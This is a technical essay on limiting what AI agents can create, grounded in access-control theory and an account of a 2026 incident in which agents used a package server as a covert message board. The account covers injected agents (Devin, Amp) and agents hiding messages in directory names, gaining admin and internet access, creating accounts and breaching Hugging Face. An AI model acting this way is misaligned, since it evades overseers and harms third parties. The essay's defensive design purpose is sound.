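# Least-privilege design for tools, channels and credentials created by AI agents

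## What agents create, and the security ideas needed to limit it

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model reads input and picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The model acts through tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, for example by searching a mailbox or running a shell command. Agents can also use tools to create things that other programs and people can then use. An agent with a shell can start a web server, save a script for later, open an account or generate an access key. A list of permitted tools therefore does not settle what an agent can do. Least privilege is an old computer security rule that each component should hold only the permissions its present task needs. For agents, the rule has to cover what they may create as well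 as what they may read or change.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven real attacks on agents, and at least two of them did damage through something new that the agent set up. A hostile web page got Devin, a coding agent, to start a web server that served its whole file system, and then to open that server to the internet with a tool meant for testing. In Amp, another coding agent, hostile text could make the agent edit its own settings file, either to approve commands in advance or to add a server the attacker controlled.

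### The parts of an agent system

For example, a software team might publish an open-source library, keep other code private, and use an assistant made up of three agents. A planner divides each task between two workers, a reader and a builder. The reader goes through the public's issue reports about the library, and the builder can see, change and test the private code. The human owner, an engineer on the team, sets the tasks and answers for the results.

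Each agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary program that passes the model its input and executes its tool calls. Tool servers are separate programs that offer tools to the harness. The builder runs code inside a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network. All three agents depend on services that others in the company also use. A package mirror keeps local copies of software packages, and a job queue holds jobs until a worker takes them. An identity provider establishes who is making a request and issues the keys that the other services accept.

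Of these parts, only the planner, the reader and the builder run a model, which hostile text can steer. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model treats text in an agent's input as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. David C explains that a model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from data. Database software does separate them, so developers have a proper fix for SQL injection, where an attacker's form entry runs as a database command. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix.

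The reader is the most exposed to steering, since anyone can file an issue report. Steering can also pass to the planner, which reads the reader's summaries, and to the builder, which reads the jobs that follow from them. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a model that acts on data must show the influence of that data in its output. The harness, sandbox, mirror, queue and identity provider are ordinary programs. Text cannot steer them as it steers a model, though it may exploit a bug in them, and they will carry out a well-formed request from a steered agent. The same is true of a tool server unless it calls a model of its own. The engineer is open to older kinds of deception, particularly after dozens of approval requests in a day.

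### One task, three new things

The engineer asks the assistant to find out why the library crashes on certain date files and to fix it. The reader finds thirty reports with sample files attached. The planner wants the builder to try the samples one at a time, separately from the nightly builds in the ordinary job queue, so the planner needs a new queue from the reader to the builder. The samples are in an unusual compressed format, so the builder writes a twenty-line converter and wants to keep it as a tool for the other twenty-nine reports. The fix then turns out to need a restricted library on the package mirror that the builder's login does not cover, so the builder needs a temporary key. By lunch the fix works, and nobody needs the queue, the converter or the key any more.

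There is no attacker in this example, and banning agents from creating things would make the system worse. Strangers' files would sit among the nightly builds without the new queue, and somebody would probably give the builder a permanent key in place of the temporary one.

A channel is anything that one agent can write to and another can read, such as a shared folder, even if nobody intended it for messages. A queue is a channel that stores messages or jobs until a receiver takes them. The converter in the example is a tool once an agent can call it. A credential is a key, token or account that makes a service accept a request. A creation right is permission to create any of these, or another agent, and is distinct from permission to use one. Five acts need separate permissions.

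| Act | New queue | Converter | Temporary key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The planner asks for a queue from reader to builder | The builder submits its script as a tool | The builder asks to download one library |
| Approve | Decision that this reader may send to this builder | Decision that this code may run, and on which files | Decision that the task needs the library, and for how long |
| Create | The queue service sets up the queue | The tool server registers the script | The identity provider issues the key |
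| Use | The reader writes and the builder takes | The builder calls the converter | The builder presents the key to the mirror |
| Delete | The queue service removes the queue and any leftover messages | The tool server removes the script | The identity provider cancels the key and the mirror stops accepting it |

Software often combines these acts. If a queue service creates a queue whenever somebody writes to an unknown name, then permission to write is also permission to create, and creation no longer requires separate approval. Creators also often get full use of what they create, but the planner only needs the queue to exist and has no reason to read the sample files.

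### Least privilege and complete mediation

The standard statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists it among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The principle is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." This limits the harm from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. The reader in the example needs access to the public reports and permission to write to one queue, but not access to the private code.

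Complete mediation is the principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, so a sentence in a job claiming to come from the planner is not enough. They also advise designers to distrust remembered authorization decisions. For example, if the mirror records that the builder may have the library, that record must stop being valid when the key does. Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which refuses access unless it is explicitly permitted, suits creation especially well because nobody can write a list of forbidden objects that includes those not yet created.

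Least privilege is hard to specify for agents because the permissions an agent needs depend on the user's latest request. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The agent needs write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs read access and no longer needs write access. They find that in practice an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whatever the task.

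Permissions that follow the task need new objects to attach to. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that a system cannot achieve least privilege unless it can create both new resources and new subjects (running components with their own permissions) as it runs. That seems right, and it means that creation rights serve least privilege as well as threaten it. They also make it harder to determine what a permission allows. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could get at file X by any means. Answering that requires checking whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether O'Hara can change the list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. For an agent, the same check has to include every queue, tool and key it could create, directly or indirectly.

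### The reference monitor

Complete mediation requires a mechanism to do the checking. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, proposed one called the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and Anderson's panel assumed that some legitimate user would be malicious and able to run any program, a description that also fits a steered agent well.

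Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamperproof, since altering it destroys every guarantee that depends on it. The system must always invoke it, and any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works. The report assessed GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against these requirements. The hardware confined user programs to their own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to examine in full.

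The assistant's planner model would be a weak monitor, even if told which requests to refuse, because it is neither small nor fully testable and may fail to refuse a request it should. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised requests 99% of the time and observe that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. An attacker who filed a hundred hostile issue reports, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Better training lowers the chance for each report, but the attacker can file more of them.

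### The confused deputy, ambient authority and capabilities

A monitor can check every request and still permit one it should refuse. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler was in a directory called SYSX and wrote usage statistics to a file there, so the operating system let it write to files in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler had permission to write to that file, though the user did not, so the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

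A confused deputy is a component tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy stresses that the compiler's code for writing output was correct when written, and became incorrect only when the compiler gained its extra permission. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have helped much, since SYSX held other sensitive files and would acquire more. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

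The builder is in the same position as the compiler. It has its own access to private code, and it takes jobs whose text originally came from strangers. If a job includes an instruction to attach a named configuration file to the reply, and that file contains passwords, the file system allows the request because it comes from the builder.

The trouble comes from ambient authority, Miller and colleagues' term for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that has no key and opens automatically for anyone approved. Agent systems accumulate this kind of authority. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977*, a security vendor's blog post, describes a client program connected to separate servers for files, databases and shell commands, where the model can use every tool and an injection in any data source can trigger any of them.

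The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits stated operations on it. If Tymshare's users had given the compiler a capability to an output file instead of a file name, nobody without access to the billing file could have made the compiler write to it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* recommends combining naming and permission in the same way for agents. In the assistant, a job would carry capabilities to the files it concerns, and the reader would have none to the passwords.

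Capabilities do not improve the judgment of the builder's model. If it holds one capability to the private code and another to a public reply, it can still copy from one to the other, which is why David C calls models "inherently confusable" deputies. He relays a rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule would stop the builder from doing its job, which is to test a stranger's sample against private code. So a designer must decide how much of the stranger's material to let the builder's model read.

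In the systems that Miller and colleagues favour, a component can pass a capability only to components it already has access to, and the system distinguishes capabilities from data. An ordinary access key, by contrast, is just a string of characters that any text queue can carry, so a new queue opens a new route for authority as well as for messages.

### The broker

A broker is a trusted component outside the model that receives requests to create or use something, checks them against policy and carries out those it allows. It serves as Anderson's reference monitor for creation requests. When the builder needs the temporary key, it asks the broker. The broker identifies the builder from its authenticated connection and ignores any sender information in the request itself. It then checks whether policy allows this library for this task. If so, it obtains the key from the identity provider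 and records the grant.

Anderson's requirements apply directly to the broker. Agents must not be able to change its policy, as they could with Amp's settings file. The queue service, the tool server and the identity provider must refuse creation requests that bypass the broker, because otherwise agents could avoid its checks by using those services directly. The broker's code and rules must also stay small enough to test.

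The broker is also a powerful deputy, because it can create every kind of object for agents that can't create them themselves. A steered planner that asks for a queue open to the internet is in the same position as the Tymshare user. The broker has to judge that request by what the planner is allowed to have for this task, rather than by what the broker itself can create.

That leaves the designer with these questions:

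- What can each agent create, counting things that appear as a side effect of an ordinary write?
- What could a component reach through a queue, tool or key that it created, alone or with another agent's help?
- Which component should request, approve, create, use and delete each kind of object, and which decisions need a human?
- How narrow should a key be, how long should it last, and may its holder pass it on?
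- Who may read a new queue, and what happens to the messages left in it?
- What must a tool written by one agent pass before another agent can call it?
- What could an outsider learn from the names, sizes and timing of new objects?
- What happens to the work, and to the secrets, if the broker stops or an attacker takes it over?

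## List everything an agent can create, including by side effect

Before deciding who may create what, a designer needs to list what each agent can already create. The list should start from the services the agent can reach, whatever their purpose, because a list based only on the agent's tools would be incomplete and misleading. For example, a tool that installs packages may also leave an entry in a cache (a store of copies kept for reuse), and other agents may be able to read that entry.

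### Five questions for each service

Start with the network rules and shared folders of each agent's sandbox. Write down every service that answers a request from there, including services that nobody meant the agent to use. Then answer these questions about each one:

1. Can the agent write there? Anything that outlasts the request counts, such as a cached download or a record of a failed search.
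2. Who else can read what it writes? Readers may include agents on other tasks, agents that will run next week and, on a public site, everybody.
3. Can names or metadata carry text? An agent that cannot choose what a file contains may still choose the file's name, folder or label.
4. Whose credential does the agent use? When several agents share one, the service cannot tell them apart by it, and nobody can withdraw it from one agent without cutting off the rest.
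5. What can the service itself reach? A service with internet access may pass on a request for an agent that has none.

A service's manual describes only its intended use, so testing is a safer way to find the answers. A tester can log in as the reader and make every kind of request the package mirror accepts, including requests for packages that do not exist. The tester then logs in as the builder and looks for anything that has changed. This will miss any channel the tester does not think of, so the list is a minimum.

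The list also goes out of date. In its technical report on the incident described below, OpenAI observes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. An upgrade to the mirror could change an answer even if nobody changes the agents. Anything an agent creates also needs its own row, because a new queue, for example, has readers, names and a credential too.

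For the software team's assistant, the first version of the list might look like this:

| Service | What agents can write | Who else can read it | Text in names or metadata | Credential | What the service can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public issue tracker | The reader adds comments and labels | Anyone | Labels | The reader's own account | The inbox of everyone following a report |
| Job queue | The planner adds jobs | Every team that runs nightly builds | Job names | One account for the whole team | The build machines |
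| Package mirror | All three agents leave a cache entry for each package they request, even one that does not exist | Everyone in the company | The requested name | One login for all three agents | The public internet |
| Private code store | The builder adds branches and changes | The team's engineers | Branch names and change descriptions | The builder's own key | The build machines, which test each new branch |
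| Tool server | The builder submits scripts | The planner and the reader, once a script is a tool | Tool names and descriptions | The builder's own key | Whatever its scripts can reach |
| Identity provider | Each request for a key adds a line to a log | Security staff | The stated reason for the request | Each agent's own identity | Every service that accepts its keys |

The mirror is the row to worry about. The planner's request for a queue from the reader to the builder needs approval, but the two can already communicate through the mirror. If the reader requests a package with an invented name, the mirror records the name, and the builder sees it when it lists the cache. A hostile issue report could steer the reader into doing this, and the text would reach the builder without passing through any of the queue's checks. The mirror may also forward the invented name to a public package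 site outside the company.

Agents at OpenAI began using a package server like this in May 2026, and they started again after the company rebuilt it.

### Notes on a package server

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, many of which have no internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so the company ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which could fetch packages from the internet and supply them to the sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company also meant most of these agents to work in isolation from one another.

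The earliest file that OpenAI has traced to an agent appeared on the server on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent needed documents on Google Drive to complete a spreadsheet but could not reach them. It tried to get Artifactory to fetch them, and the failed attempt left a file on the server. On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file but could not reach it either. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it saved a note on Artifactory that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

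By the next day, other agents exploring the server had begun to find such notes and add their own. They could do this without breaking anything because the shared credential OpenAI had given them to download packages also let them write files. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach*, which covers a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, describes how the notes grew into a message board. Agents in separate experiments answered requests, assigned each other work and left scripts so that another agent could continue where they had stopped.

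By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. The first warning came around the same time, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and found cases of forbidden internet access.

In an unrelated experiment on 26 May, agents with controlled web access also created things outside OpenAI. They found access tokens that users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed, and used them to create a repository there, then a small web application. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, but an inventory limited to its own services would have missed the repository and the application.

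Agents went further in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. On 26 June, agents used another unknown flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator access to Artifactory. They created two administrator accounts, then installed plugins that let them run their own commands on the server. Less than seven weeks after the first note, agents had created channels, credentials and tools on a service for delivering packages.

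On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

It continued until the agents' activity overloaded the server late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the extra accounts, repositories and plugins and took the server offline. By 6 July, OpenAI had a rebuilt server running. The company removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the functions with the known flaws and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or why communication between the agents mattered. The cyber tests resumed on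 7 July.

### The board returns in directory names

The message board was back on 8 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of its return. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI.

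The main board began with an agent whose ExploitGym task was impossible. While looking for a way around the task, it saw in Artifactory's cache what other agents had been fetching and realized that they were running in parallel. It also found that it could create directories in the cache, and made several as tests. About seven hours later, it created one whose name was a request for help. Other agents listed the cache, read the name and replied with directories of their own. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

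OpenAI had taken away the shared credential, but agents could still create directories without it. According to METR, this required only the minimum permissions for installing packages, and Artifactory is not explicitly designed to hide one user's activity from another. Permission to install software therefore let the agents create channels, although no one had given them a right to do so.

Agents also left messages in other ways on the same server, which responders had just rebuilt and restricted. About five hours before the first message on the main board, other agents had started a smaller board by asking Artifactory for web pages with invented names, which the server then stored. The agent that started the main board did not know about the smaller one. Some agents also wrote messages in the property fields attached to cached files.

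Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the main board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, with the files split across many directory names. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and unknown software flaws to break into part of Hugging Face's production systems. By 19 July, agents also had administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

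These numbers exclude the May and June board, which METR did not examine. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from entries stored on the server. The number of attackers is probably less reliable because it depends on judgments about what each agent was doing. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes. They did not check OpenAI's separate report, although OpenAI's staff answered their questions and supplied all the data they used.

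The two accounts differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes agents looking for the solutions to their tasks online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing, according to OpenAI.

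OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the following day. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also shut down six groups of programs that agents had started on the company's servers.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model had already found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that anyone could read. They used it to create a new administrator credential for themselves. Agents in separate runs, on separate models, could therefore inherit authority through files that nobody had deleted. An inventory should record what remains after a run ends, as well as what an agent can create during the run.

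### What missing least privilege explains

The agents needed to download packages, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they needed to upload any files. A download-only credential would have blocked the file-based notes in May, but it might not have blocked the directory names in July. To stop those, the server would have had to refuse new names from agents, or each run would have needed a cache that other runs could not see. Separate caches require more storage and repeated downloads, which a company might well accept for agents that are supposed to be isolated.

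Many sandboxes presented the same shared credential, so it could not be used to identify which agent had written a note, and revoking it would have cut off every agent that used it. The agents also started from this credential when they obtained administrator access on 26 June.

Artifactory's internet access mattered even more. OpenAI had put the server between the sandboxes and the public package sites so that agents would not need direct internet access, but the server then needed it. When agents got Artifactory to send other requests for them, it became a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

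The server was therefore a mediator, and it served a sensible security purpose by removing the direct connection between each sandbox and the internet. But it also meant that agents that could not contact each other directly could all contact the same server, Artifactory. Any mediator can have this effect, including a broker, so the broker needs its own row in the inventory. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these sandboxes as part of a wider redesign.

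The July rebuild suggests how far narrower permissions can help. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Early on 8 July an agent succeeded, and the message board returned later that day. The rebuild had closed the routes responders knew about, but the agents then used others. A fuller inventory might have revealed the directory names, since anyone asking whether names could carry text would have had a reason to try creating a directory. It would have been much less likely to reveal the unknown flaw that agents used to reach the internet.

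### What it does not explain

Flaws in Artifactory gave agents administrator access in June and internet access in both May and July. Permissions depend on the software that enforces them, and Artifactory enforced them wrongly. Least privilege can still limit how much flawed software an agent can reach. The June flaw was in an old function for renewing access tokens, and OpenAI blocked that function in the rebuild while still letting agents fetch packages. But a package server has to leave some functions open to be useful, and one of those may also have a flaw.

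Agents can communicate through a public website, without a software flaw or a server inside the company. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents were deliberately given open internet access. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-hosting site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. None of the agents had broken out of its sandbox. The inventory would have listed GitHub as a place where agents could write and anyone could read, and the testers would have had to decide whether the test needed that.

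Training also played a part. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that drove most of the July attack, and found that the model had increasingly probed and exploited its surroundings, especially when its expected tools were missing or broken. Some of those attempts earned a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original broke into the place where it was stored, copied it and received the reward.

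The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level during the training run, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of training in which agents used an official tool to work together. Often one agent left a note as a memory aid, and another found it and realised that they could communicate. A designer should therefore treat any scratch space that outlasts a single run as a possible channel, even if it is only meant to help one agent remember things.

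The model behind the July board had also been in training while the earlier board was active. Erasing the server removed the old messages but did not undo that training, which may partly explain why a new board appeared so quickly.

The tasks gave agents a motive to look for other routes. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from that group. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

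In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the harness and instructions from its public ChatGPT product. This is the company's own result, and it calls its work on this preliminary. Limits on what agents can create would still be necessary, because even a rare behaviour is likely to occur when tens of thousands of agents run at once, and a single agent's message was enough to start the main board.

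Finally, people at OpenAI saw the board twice before the rebuild and did not stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings, and *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI largely accepts this criticism. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says in its blog post that they should have.

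Better detection might also have helped. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying the incident, so it is weaker evidence about how the software would handle something unfamiliar. On 27 June, the responders had already identified the message board and the staff on call still let the run continue, so detection was not the problem that day.

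OpenAI is now writing rules for when to escalate such cases, and they cover unauthorised coordination between agents. A team can start by adding two columns to its inventory, one for the person responsible for each service and one for what to do when an unlisted item appears there. For the package mirror, the instruction could be for whoever is on call to pause every agent that can read the new item until the person responsible has explained it.

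## Work out what authority each right to create can lead to

An inventory records what each agent can create, but not what the agent could gain by creating it. The new queue from the reader to the builder cannot itself read private code or publish a release, but whether it is harmless depends on who else can add items to it and remove them. A designer therefore has to trace the consequences of each right to create until no new ones appear.

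The safety question, as security researchers call it, is whether a component can ever obtain a particular permission, given the permissions that exist today. It covers any sequence of allowed steps, including steps that create new things. For the software team's assistant, the designer might ask whether the reader could ever obtain the private code, or whether the builder could ever publish a release of the library.

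### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formalizes this question. It describes a system's permissions as a table called the access matrix, with a row for each subject (a component that can act) and a column for each object (anything a subject can act on, including other subjects). Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject holds over the column's object, such as read, write or own.

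The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a list of basic operations, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, one command creates a file and enters "own" in the creator's cell for it. Another checks for "own" before letting the owner give somebody else the right to read the file.

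A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not have it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Some leaks are acceptable, since any useful system lets owners share things. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing the subject that plans to share the right from the matrix before the test, along with any other subjects it trusts not to pass the right on. In an agent system, the broker is the obvious candidate for removal. An agent that reads strangers' text should stay in the matrix, however well it has behaved so far.

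### Why no general test exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. In their proof, the matrix simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can run any program. Each square of the tape becomes a subject. The symbol on the square becomes a right that the subject holds over itself, and "own" rights link each square to the next. When the machine moves past the last square, a command creates a new subject for the next square. A particular right appears only if the program reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will reach that state, so none can tell for every system whether the right will leak.

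The right to create lets the access matrix grow without limit, like the tape of a Turing machine. Without that right, the matrix can take only a finite number of forms, so an algorithm can decide whether a given authority is reachable, although the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

Banning deletion does not make the question decidable, even if each command tests for only two rights, as Bishop notes in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. The question becomes decidable if each command tests for only one right. Ordinary rules often need two tests, for example "an agent may attach a key to a tool if it owns the tool and holds the key."

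Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems where each command performs a single operation. Any possible leak then needs at most g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1 commands, where g is the number of kinds of right, s the number of subjects and o the number of objects, including subjects. Three agents, six services and five kinds of right would give a limit of 201. They admit that the restriction is unrealistic. A command with one operation cannot both create a queue and give somebody a right over it. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found that the proof of this case's difficulty wrongly assumed that deletions could be ignored. UC Davis' *Lecture 2, April 1* (2026), part of a computer security course, still lists the case as decidable.

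| Restriction on the system | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No deletion | No |
| No deletion, and one test per command | Yes |
| One operation per command | Yes |
| No creation | Yes, but probably slowly |
| Take-grant rules, explained below | Yes, and quickly |
| Sandhu's limits on creation, explained below | Yes |

### What undecidability means for one deployment

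The result rules out a single tool that certifies every system, but a designer may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to checking whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can do this for every grammar, but a test exists that works for most real programming languages. A grammar that passes is unambiguous, while one that fails may or may not be.

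A real deployment is also finite, because the queue service and the cloud account both have limits. The question is therefore decidable in principle, but not necessarily easy. With three agents, nine objects (the agents and six services) and five kinds of right, the matrix has 135 possible entries. Each may be present or absent, so there are about 4 × 10^40 possible matrices.

The designer can avoid searching them by using a cautious approximation that ignores every deletion and treats all the queues an agent could create as one queue with their combined rights. Commands in this model test only whether rights are present, so extra rights can enable commands but never block them. With a fixed set of objects and no deletions, the 135 entries can only be filled, so the check ends after at most 135 additions. If the forbidden right has not appeared by then, the real system cannot leak it either,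 provided that the matrix and commands describe that system correctly.

If the right does appear, it may be a false alarm. For example, the approximation may combine two keys that the agent could never hold at the same time. False alarms can also come from policies that test for something's absence, such as "the agent may post in public if it has not read private code," because the check has to assume that an agent can pass any such test.

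### How creation can reverse a one-way permission

The take-grant model is a simpler set of rules for passing rights between components, and it shows how creating a component that holds no rights can still help its creator gain authority. The model represents a system as a graph, with arrows for rights. A component with the take right over another can copy any right the other holds. A component with the grant right over another can give it any right of its own. An active component can also create a new component, active or passive, and receive any rights over it.

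Suppose that X has the take right over Y and may read Z. Y has no rights at all. The arrangement looks one-way, as if X were a supervisor that could use whatever its worker acquired. Z might be a folder of customer records that the worker should never see. The UC Davis lecture shows how Y can still obtain the right to read Z:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y creates V | Y has the take and grant rights over V |
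| 2 | X takes the grant right over V from Y | X can now give rights to V |
| 3 | X grants V its right to read Z | V holds the right to read Z |
| 4 | Y takes that right from V | Y can read Z |

V does not have to do anything, and could be as passive as a shared folder.

Y could not have obtained the right without creating something, because its first right can only be over an object it creates itself. Taking and granting only copy existing rights. Y holds no take right, so it cannot take anything. Nobody can grant Y a right directly either, because that requires the grant right over Y, which nobody has at the start and so nobody can ever copy. X cannot change this by creating new objects, because its rights over them do not give anybody a grant right over Y.

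Every step follows the rules, so a monitor that checked each one separately would allow all four. X has to cooperate, because it takes the grant right in step 2 and uses it in step 3. Bishop distinguishes this sharing from theft, where no original holder of the right gives it away. Y cannot steal the right to read Z here, since that would require a take right over X and nobody has one. That might satisfy a designer of ordinary software, but if X is an agent, a prompt injection may be enough to make it cooperate.

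Bishop shows that when two active components cooperate and either one holds a take or grant right over the other, rights can pass in both directions. A designer who lets a planner use everything its workers hold should therefore assume that the workers could receive everything the planner holds, unless something prevents the workers from creating things or the planner from granting rights.

Take-grant systems can create any number of objects, yet an algorithm can determine whether a component can obtain a right, in time proportional to the size of the starting graph. It checks for a component that holds the right, an active component that can collect it, another that can deliver it, and a suitable chain of take and grant rights between those two. The algorithm does not have to simulate each creation, because the rules for which chains are suitable already account for the effects of creating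 objects.

The lecture also shows how to count the fewest components that must act for a right to spread. In its worked example, at least four of the eight active components must act. For agents, this count is a useful measure of how many an attacker would have to steer.

### Sandhu's limits on creation

Real systems have more varied rules than take and grant. In *The Schematic Protection Model* (1988), Sandhu aimed to allow this variety while keeping the safety question answerable. In his model, every component and object has a type that is fixed when it is created. An administrator decides in advance which types exist and what each may do. A relation called can-create lists which types may create which, for example that a planner may create a queue.

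Sandhu draws this relation as a graph, with an arrow from each type to every type it may create. His main condition is that the graph has no cycles, except that a type may create more of its own type. If planners can create builders, then builders must not be able to create planners, directly or through other types. With a limited number of types and no cycles, a chain of creations soon runs out of new types.

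A type that can create its own type could still produce an endless chain. Sandhu requires attenuation here, meaning that the child is no more powerful than its parent. The child starts with no right that its parent lacks. If the parent receives a right over the child, the parent must also have that right over itself. Otherwise, other components might be able to connect to the child in ways they could not connect to the parent. Under these conditions, the analysis does not have to follow further generations separately, and the safety question becomes decidable.

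Sandhu assumes the worst case, where every component cooperates. He shows that the analysis can ignore revocation as long as anything revoked could be restored. In an agent system, cancelling a key therefore does not make a policy safer if the agent can ask for another.

He found no realistic policy that broke his conditions and could not be rewritten to meet them. Agent systems may be an exception, because many harnesses let any agent start any kind of agent. If the planner can start builders and a builder can start a planner to divide up a large job, the graph has a cycle. The team can remove the cycle by making the builder ask the existing planner for help.

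A decidable policy may still be dangerous. Sandhu requires attenuation only when a subject creates another of its own type, and he describes an ordinary user creating a very powerful system manager for experiments. That is acceptable if the manager is isolated, but an agent that creates a stronger agent usually does so to use it on the real system. The stricter rule in Bishop's summary of the model, that a child may never have more rights than its parent, is a better default for agents.

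The designer should therefore fix the types before the agents run, draw the can-create graph and remove every cycle between different types. Anything an agent creates should have no more authority than the agent has for the current task. If a task needs something with more authority, the broker should decide separately whether to allow it, and the designer should include it in the safety check.

Labels also need a fixed set of values. *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Finite Attribute Domains*, by Rajkumar and Sandhu, proves that safety is decidable for one model with finite sets of attribute values, even if the system can create any number of objects. For instance, the broker could label each new queue "public" or "private", but it should not base permissions on labels that agents write in their own words.

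### Pods and cloud roles

The services that agents run on often let them create things without narrowing the permissions those things receive. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, starts them in units called pods. Each pod has a service account, an identity with its own permissions. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace, a section of the system, can normally choose any service account in that namespace.

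Suppose the builder may create pods to run its tests but may not read the team's passwords. A deployment program in the same namespace has a service account that can read them. The builder can create a pod that runs under that account and prints the passwords to the test log. Kubernetes checks that the builder may create pods, but by default it does not check whether the builder has the permissions of the account the pod uses. The right to create pods in a namespace can therefore give the builder the permissions of any service account in that namespace.

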